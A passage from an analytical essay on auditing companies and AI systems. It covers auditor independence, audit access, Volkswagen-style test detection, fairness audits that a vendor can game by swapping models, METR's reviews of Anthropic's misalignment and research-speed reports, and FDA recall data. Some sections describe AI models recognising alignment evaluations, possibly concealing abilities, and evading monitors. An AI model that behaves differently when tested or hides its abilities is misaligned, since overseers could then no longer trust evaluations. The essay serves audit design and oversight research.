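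EU legislators responded mainly by specifying what the assessor must do. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, was written to require a surveillance audit at least once a year and an unannounced one at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, but they can't apply to two at once and must disclose earlier refusals.

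### X replaces its auditor

A company that chooses its auditor can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor under the DSA, failed the company on two duties concerning systemic risk. According to Albert, this was partly because X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It presented this purely as a safeguard, and FTI thought it should also have considered the risks of leaving the posts up.

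For the next audit, X hired BDO, a member of the coalition that had advised against many conclusions on duties under investigation. The Commission was still investigating how X handled systemic risk, so X could predict how BDO would treat that part of the audit. The table compares FTI's conclusions, as Albert reports them, with those in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*.

| Duty | FTI, first audit | BDO, second audit |
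|---|---|---|
| Consider how features such as recommendations and advertising affect systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Take measures to reduce those risks | Negative | No conclusion |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | No conclusion, because FTI could not verify that X had kept them | Positive or positive with comments |

BDO said it withheld conclusions on 10 duties because it had not seen the Commission's evidence, the same reason the coalition gave. FTI had not seen that evidence either, but it reached conclusions from what X could and could not show. BDO's withheld conclusions still counted against X, because they were the only reason X's overall opinion was negative.

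X may have changed auditors for other reasons, such as price, and the DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor. Pornhub, by contrast, kept FTI after a negative conclusion. Whatever X's motive, a reader of the second report can't tell whether X has fixed the two faults FTI found. Other audit firms will have noticed that the only firm to fail a platform on systemic risk in the first round lost that client.

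### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Why it may fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't pick a lenient assessor or dismiss a strict one | The company can still bribe whoever arrives |
| Pooled fees | The company no longer pays the assessor directly | Lenient assessors still get more work if companies choose |
| Rotation | No assessor depends on one client for long | Assessors still want to appeal to the next client |
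| Repeat checks | A false report may come to light | Being caught may cost less than being strict |
| Liability | A careless report can cost far more than the fee | Courts take years, and assessors may avoid giving opinions |
| Public appointment | An authority picks the assessor and can replace a weak one | The authority may lack money, expertise or political support |

Rotation has the weakest record. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports. Rotation also loses what the assessor has learned about the company. If the company chooses the successor, it can use rotation to replace a critical assessor.

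Repeat checks look more promising because a few of them can deter many false reports. If an authority rechecks one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 11% chance of avoiding a recheck on all ten (0.8¹⁰). Combining these checks with pooled fees need not be expensive. If 40 vendors of hiring software each need a €25,000 audit and the fund also pays for 8 full repeat audits, the total is €1.2 million, or €30,000 per vendor. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept such a levy.

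*Liability* is the only one of these remedies that gives patients a chance of compensation. This mattered in the PIP case because the manufacturer had become insolvent. But the threat of lawsuits did not make TÜV careful enough in time, and fear of liability may be one reason DSA auditors withhold conclusions. Contracts can also weaken the threat. In its report, BDO accepts no responsibility to anyone but X, as far as the law allows, unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

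*Public appointment* moves the problem to the authority. The Gujarat court turned to private auditors because public inspectors seemed to be failing, and the state's regulator then hardly read the audit reports because it did not trust them. Choosing assessors by random draw requires less judgement from the authority than picking each one itself, and leaves less room for favouritism.

India has adopted random assignment nationally, in environmental audit rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules also bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the guidelines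 let plants negotiate the fee, India will have dropped a part of the Gujarat reform that may be as important as random assignment.

### From chimneys to software

The conflict of interest almost certainly carries over to software, since auditors want to be hired again whatever they are auditing. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in credit ratings. When two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors, their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. There is also some evidence that reputation can counter this conflict, since even in Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more.

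The remedies are harder to apply to algorithmic audits. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods against a numerical limit, so a consistent gap between their results pointed to false reporting. BDO warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring X's compliance can give materially different results. If two auditors disagree about whether X has properly assessed its recommendation system, a third opinion won't prove that either was dishonest. A bonus for matching the second auditor could make things worse by rewarding the most conventional answer.

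Some software audits are much closer to the Gujarat case. Once a law fixes the statistic, the version of the program and the set of applications, a second auditor should get exactly the same impact ratio as the first. That makes the check easier than at a factory, where emissions change from week to week. Bias audits of hiring tools would therefore be a good place to try randomly assigning auditors and repeating their checks. Repeat checks would catch an auditor who reported a false ratio, but they would not show whether the ratio required by law is informative.

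The small number of auditors is also an obstacle to assigning them randomly to frontier developers. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, and choosing randomly among three or four would change much less. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so an assignment should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

Honest reports also need a regulator that acts on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because they could lose their electricity, and few software companies face a comparable threat.

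The PIP case suggests that comparing records that ought to agree would be a cheaper improvement. An auditor could compare the computing time a frontier developer bought with the training runs it disclosed, much as TÜV could have compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made. The auditor would need complete records, however, and PIP hid its orders for industrial gel whenever auditors were due.

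## Whether the company can control what the assessor sees

An honest auditor can judge only the evidence she receives. A software company has even more control over that evidence than PIP had, because it usually runs the computers that store the records and answer the auditor's queries.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access, which most audits of the leading AI models relied on at the time, with two deeper kinds. White-box access covers the model's inner workings, above all its parameters. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documents and the company's own test results. The table also includes public outputs, which anyone can collect.

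| Access | What an assessor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | What the system did in the cases people can see | What it did in all other cases, and why |
| Black-box queries | How the system answers inputs that the assessor chooses | How it answers inputs that nobody tried |
| Parameters | Which inputs would change a result, and which abilities the model has but doesn't normally show | Whether staff followed their procedures |
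| Training data and code | Where a fault probably came from, and whom the data leave out | How customers use the product |
| Internal documents and staff | What the company tested, knew and decided | Whatever staff conceal or never looked for |

An auditor with access to the model's parameters doesn't have to guess which inputs to try. Suppose she wants to know whether a small change to a CV can push an applicant far down the list. With black-box access, she has to try one change after another, but if she has the parameters, she can calculate how much each part of the CV affects the score and go straight to the changes that matter most. She can use the same technique to find instructions that get a chatbot past its safeguards.

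The assessor can also train the model a little further. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin but gives expert instructions after a few hundred training examples, it already had the knowledge. A black-box test might have recorded only refusals. This matters a great deal for a frontier developer, because anyone who stole the parameters could do the same training.

Still, black-box access is enough for many purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers are concrete evidence about the particular system and the method works whatever the system's internals. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring program scores two names differently may need nothing more. But the paper overstates this by calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". They are faithful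 only if the company gives the auditor the same system as its customers and the system can't distinguish the auditor's queries from the customers'.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in millions of diesel cars that detected these conditions, partly from how little the steering wheel moved. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed.

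The laboratories measured correctly, and they tested the same cars that customers bought. Researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators in September 2015. The researchers could detect the problem without the software's code because the software did not recognise their measurements as a test.

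A vendor can easily spot an audit if the auditor submits 300 matched pairs of CVs from a new account in one afternoon. A dishonest vendor could add a rule that gives both CVs in such a pair the same score. To avoid this, the auditor could send the CVs through several employers' normal accounts over a few weeks. She could also study scores that the program gave last year, before anyone had planned an audit, provided that the vendor kept them and has not altered them.

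Recent AI models often recognise evaluations even though nobody has programmed them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### What a limited number of queries can prove

A company can also mislead an auditor without recognising her queries. It can answer all of them truthfully, receive its certificate, and then switch to a program that gives the same answers to those queries and different answers to everything else. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't prevent this.

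Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, define what an audit would need to withstand such a replacement. Their measure is the gap between two groups' selection rates, known as demographic parity. The auditor knows what family of programs the company's program belongs to, but not which member it is. She asks some questions and estimates the gap. Her audit is *manipulation-proof* to within a tolerance ε if

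|gap(*h*) − estimate| ≤ ε

for every program *h* in the family that would have given the same answers. Whichever of those programs the company uses afterwards, her estimate remains accurate.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, with between one and seven years of experience.

| Years of experience | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
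| Women | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The auditor knows that the program invites everyone with at least some minimum number of years, but not what the minimum is. There are eight possibilities, counting a program that invites nobody. She asks about applicants with four, six and five years, in that order. The program rejects the first and invites the other two, so the minimum must be five years. With that minimum, the program invites 60 men and 30 women, a gap of 30 percentage points in favour of men. The company can't change the minimum without contradicting one of its three answers, so the audit is manipulation-proof with a tolerance of zero.

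If the program can treat each level of experience in any way, the same three answers don't show how it treats applicants with one, two, three or seven years, so 16 different programs fit them. One is the program above. Another invites everyone except those with four or seven years. It invites 70 men and 80 women, a gap of 10 points in favour of *women*. The company could have the second program audited and then sell the first. The auditor's safest estimate would be halfway between the two gaps, at 10 points in favour of men, and it could be wrong by 20 points.

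Yan and Zhang found the best possible deterministic method for choosing the questions and a randomised one that matches it. Both methods require the auditor to know which family the program belongs to. She therefore has a reason to want the code even if she cares only about results. In the example, three questions were enough because she knew that the program applied a simple minimum.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, a 2024 paper, proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries estimates demographic parity better than random sampling does. Most modern AI models resemble this case. In the paper's experiments, models with more capacity, meaning more freedom to fit complicated patterns, were harder to audit robustly. An assessor can still use a random sample to measure the program that answered the queries, but this doesn't stop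 the company from deploying a different one.

*Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines how much room this leaves the company. It considers an auditor who certifies a program before release after seeing its decisions on a limited number of cases, and counts the cases in which a changed decision would widen the gap between groups. If the program invites 1,500 of 5,000 men and 1,500 of 5,000 women, the company could favour men by rejecting any of the 1,500 invited women or inviting any of the 3,500 rejected men, so there are 5,000 such cases. An auditor who checks 500 applicants leaves at least 4,500 of these cases unchecked. Even if all 500 were invited women, the company could later reject the other 1,000, which would cut the share of women invited from 30% to 10% without changing any decision the auditor recorded.

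*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) also shows that a provider can manipulate the usual black-box fairness test, in which the auditor collects a set of inputs and compares the results for two groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, even without manipulation, comparing several groups requires a minimum number of queries, which rises with the complexity of the family of programs.

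### What the auditor knows in advance

An auditor who already knows something about the right answers is harder to deceive. Suppose experienced recruiters have privately assessed 200 applicants for her, and the vendor advertises that its program agrees with recruiters 90% of the time. To hide a gap in selection rates between men and women, the vendor changes 30 of the program's answers. If the program and the recruiters had agreed on all 30, agreement falls from 180 cases to 150, or 75%. The auditor sees equal selection rates, but she also sees that agreement is well below the advertised 90%, so she has good reason to ask why.

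This works only if the vendor doesn't know what the recruiters decided. If the auditor takes her 200 applicants from a public dataset, the vendor can look up the recruiters' decisions and choose changes that keep both figures acceptable. Even if those decisions are secret, the auditor can miss some deceptions. If the program had wrongly rejected 30 good women, inviting them for the audit would raise its agreement with the recruiters, and the program would look both fair and accurate.

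An assessor with access to the parameters can help detect a replacement more directly. She computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program's files, a short code that in practice changes whenever the files do. An authority can later compute the fingerprint of the version that employers are using and compare the two. The authority has to do this on the machine that runs the program, since a vendor could otherwise send the old files. A vendor that retrains its program every night would also fail the comparison, even if it had no intent to deceive.

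Checking that the software on sale has the same digital fingerprint as the software tested would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars that regulators tested already contained the cheating software. It detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Someone reading conventional code might find a rule like that, but nobody can yet read the billions of parameters in a large neural network well enough to be sure there isn't one.

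### METR reads Anthropic's self-assessment

An assessor of a frontier developer usually needs internal documents and conversations with staff as well as the model. The non-profit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and METR's access has changed a lot in a year.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts with and without redactions, written answers and interviews with staff. METR thought this a good start, but said its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to its questions. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February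 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

Anthropic's next self-assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), came in August. It considers, among other things, whether misalignment could cause a catastrophe, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It makes its case in eight claims, including that the models are probably not concealing strong abilities, that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models might conceal more ability than Anthropic believes.

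In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

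They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk in July had been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their main reason will no longer apply once models become capable enough, though good safeguards might still work.

Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version could not have discovered this.

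The review is good evidence that an outsider can improve on a self-assessment even with modest access, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's account was complete, because the reviewers worked only from a document Anthropic wrote. They could test the document's reasoning but not look for incidents it omitted.

### Employee-like access, with redactions

METR had already begun a much deeper assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

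METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is public. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

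In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material, and include a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

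The table helps readers see that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they can't weigh that evidence themselves. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5. The obvious remedy would be to have a second evaluator make its own estimate from the same evidence before reading METR's, much as engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

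The deeper access also let METR compare what Anthropic wrote for the public with what it wrote internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version of the August report, Anthropic described AI as speeding up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

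Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor who could read only the public report would have had little basis for that second conclusion.

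### Why companies limit access

Companies have three main reasons to keep assessors out, and none of them is merely an excuse.

Security is the most serious reason for frontier developers to limit an assessor's access, because parameters could be stolen and findings misused. The second reason is trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't publish. Someone who worries about a race between AI developers may even see a public benefit in this secrecy, since a technique that speeds up research at one company would, if published, speed it up at others. The third reason is privacy. An auditor of the ranking program wants thousands of real CVs, whose owners never agreed to let her read them.

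Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to meet the security objection. The company can keep the parameters on its own servers and let auditors run their calculations there, which gives them most of the benefits of white-box access without a copy. Like Brundage and colleagues, they would also have auditors work on the company's premises. Contracts could make the auditors liable for leaks. These measures would probably meet the objection for most audits, because the people who built the model already work under similar conditions.

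For the ranking program, the auditor could write a script that compares men's and women's scores, run it on the vendor's server, and take away only the summary figures. Figures for very small groups can still identify someone. If only two applicants over sixty applied to an employer, publishing their average score reveals a good deal about each. The usual solution is to suppress such figures, but then the audit has no results for the groups that already have little data.

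When an auditor works on the company's machines, the company can also log what she does. It may learn her test cases and train the next version of its system on them. The European Commission can order developers of general-purpose models to switch off such logging, and a private auditor could ask for the same in her contract.

Anthropic has given outside researchers more access than a secure room provides. The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally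 privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted content.

These terms are better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. They also allow narrower redactions than the November assessment, where Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Much will depend on how the company interprets the categories. "Model architectures" could cover a few technical diagrams or most of what explains why a model improved.

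Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which removes the incentive that distorted the audits in Gujarat. But an evaluator that needs deep access still has a reason to please the company, which decides whether to invite it back. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank can't remove those examiners after a critical report, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. The Illinois law will make the audit compulsory, but developers will still choose the auditor and redact the public report.

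## Whether faults are found and reported after release

Even an auditor with good access examines a system for only a few weeks or months, while people may use it for years. The case for monitoring depends on somebody noticing and reporting the faults that appear in those years. Medical devices offer the longest test, because the United States has combined approval before sale with compulsory reports from manufacturers since 1984. By August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 950 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology.

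### From clearance to recall

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, can compare it with an earlier program that does the same job. Clearance does not require a prospective test on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Many AI devices therefore go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation.

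After release, the manufacturer must send the FDA an *adverse-event report* if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The deadline is 30 days in most cases and 5 days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. If a device is faulty, the manufacturer usually starts a *recall* itself. It may take the product back or correct it where it is, which for software often means sending out an update.

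A manufacturer that wants to change its device significantly normally needs a new clearance. But under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves specified updates in advance. Suppose the maker of the brain-scan program expects to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could allow the maker to release the retrained version without asking the FDA again if it still finds at least 92% of the bleeds in 1,000 stored scans. The FDA reviews the test beforehand, but the manufacturer runs it and judges the result. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory professionals. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August 2025 version, which also explains when a change still needs a new application.

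### What the FDA asks for after release

The FDA has settled much less about how manufacturers should check an AI device once hospitals are using it. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing such devices throughout their lives (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft is still not final, but in October 2026 the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

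The FDA accepts the main argument for monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how people measure the performance of AI devices in practice, observed that manufacturers test many of these devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

In August 2026 the FDA went further in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might have to repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. Lenz, who advises on device regulation, adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been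 reluctant to make them. The FDA's paper does not commit the agency to any change, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on it.

Whether this exchange would be safe depends on how well the existing system finds faults.

### How many devices manufacturers recalled

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times, including 109 recalls for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through 510(k). But a few devices with many recalls each strongly affect the 43% figure. As a share of devices rather than recalls, about 3.4% had a recall within a year and 8.2% within five years.

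*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, with a median time to recall of 458 days. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they do not confirm each other independently. The table shows how recalls in the second study varied with two device features.

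| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Manufacturers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. Most of that difference disappears when Ren and colleagues adjust for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than the difference between them. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).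 But they did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which may explain part of the disagreement. Clinical testing before sale probably prevents some recalls, but these data are not enough to estimate how many.

The early recalls suggest that clearance misses faults that a year of ordinary use exposes. They can also count as successes for monitoring, since somebody found the faults. But a recall rate includes only detected faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found that 5.8% had a recall, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The lower rate may mean that AI devices are more reliable or that their faults are harder to detect.

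The low recall rate for software without hardware has the same two explanations. A nurse may be less likely to notice a wrong probability than a broken cable. A third explanation is that manufacturers can fix software in a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count such fixes. They also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also sell more units and employ more people to look for faults, in which case some of their extra recalls reflect wider use and closer checking rather than early launches.

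### What the incident reports contain

Adverse-event reports do not seem to be a reliable early warning of recalls. Ren and colleagues searched for the 43 recalled devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. They found nothing in MAUDE for 29 of the devices, and nothing in either source for 22. They matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed a few. Even so, many manufacturers evidently learned of their faults in some other way, perhaps from their own tests or from complaints too minor to report.

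Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in MAUDE for 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, an average of little more than one per device. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may be more careful about reporting, and MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it or conclude from these counts that the two products are unusually bad.

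The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None included the event's location, about a third lacked its date, and about two thirds did not show whether a health professional had reported it. A manufacturer needs such details to discover, for example, that its program fails only on one hospital's equipment.

The categories can mislead too. The reports include two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. Another report describes an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a problem, and the maker traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. A remote monitoring system had only two reports, both classed as malfunctions, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again. Ranking devices by their number of reports would have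 put that system near the bottom.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known fault in a medical prediction program was found without any of these mechanisms. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient record software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although it had not gone through FDA clearance.

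Epic measured the model by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then compared the scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total.

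One reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises. The prediction is correct but doesn't help the doctor, who already suspected sepsis. Counting such predictions as successes makes the model look better than it is. Epic had also tested the model against a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria.

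In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed these criticisms. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same patients, in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The table also includes the range of earlier outside results from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

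| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in Epic's own tests | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUC at the University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | |
| AUC in earlier outside tests, lowest to highest | 0.47 to 0.83 | |
| AUC in four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, same four systems | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

For the last row, Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

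The second version did better at every site, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alert score needed to catch 60% of the remaining cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more patients than it expected. No single test before sale could have given every hospital the right setting, and the researchers advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients.

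A customer found the original fault by comparing stored scores with patients' records. This was a second-party check, not an independent audit, because the hospital was running the model itself. The case supports monitoring in one respect, since data from actual use revealed a fault that Epic's tests had not. But it counts against leaving the monitoring to the provider, whose own figures had looked good. It doesn't justify relying on customers either. Hundreds of hospitals could have made the same comparison, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally.

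In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still running the first version, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic had released a replacement. Some may have found that it worked well enough for their patients, as the best results in the table suggest it could, but nobody outside those organisations can tell which of them had checked whether it did.

### Why wrong scores go unreported

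An implant that ruptures needs surgery, and the French authorities inspected PIP after its implants had ruptured unusually often. A wrong score from an algorithm seldom produces an event that anyone would report. Suppose a program that looks for cancer in scans normally misses 10% of cases, and a new scanner raises this to 15%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, it now misses 150 instead of 100. Doctors expect some misses, and the extra 50 look like the others. If they report one miss in a hundred, the database receives one or two reports instead of one, and no official would notice the difference.

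Babic and colleagues give a similar example. If a program puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for it. If it gives the same figure to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the program is clearly wrong. The error exists only in the group, while MAUDE collects reports about individual events.

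People also don't report faults in a system they don't know about. If a patient waits too long because a program ranked her low on a list, her record will show the delay but may not show the score that caused it. Doctors who know about a program may stop looking at it when it proves useless, and nobody has to report that a device is being ignored.

Faults are also harder to find in hiring and lending. A patient with sepsis usually stays in hospital, so her record eventually shows whether the model was right. When an employer rejects an applicant, neither of them learns how well she would have done the job, and a bank doesn't find out whether someone it turned down would have repaid a loan. If the vendor of the ranking program corrects only the errors it hears about, which are high scores given to people who turned out to be poor employees, the program may become stricter without becoming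 more accurate.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. When a correct alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks like a false alarm.

### What logs and outcome checks can repair

Supporters of monitoring can reply that these are failings of incident reports, and that monitoring doesn't have to wait for incidents. The Michigan researchers needed only scores and records that the hospital already kept. For the 2026 study, the hospitals ran the old version silently while staff saw alerts from the new one, so the two could be compared directly. Each site analysed its own data, so no patient records had to leave it. The ranking program's vendor could compare a new version with the old one in the same way if employers stored both sets of scores.

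This works well for faults that show up in records. A hospital that compared scores with outcomes every few months could have found the sepsis model's weakness much sooner than 2021. Babic and colleagues also propose that manufacturers report every quarter whether they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which hospitals use a device, and that they check performance across different groups of patients. Such reports would still come from the manufacturer, but a regulator could compare them with hospitals' own results.

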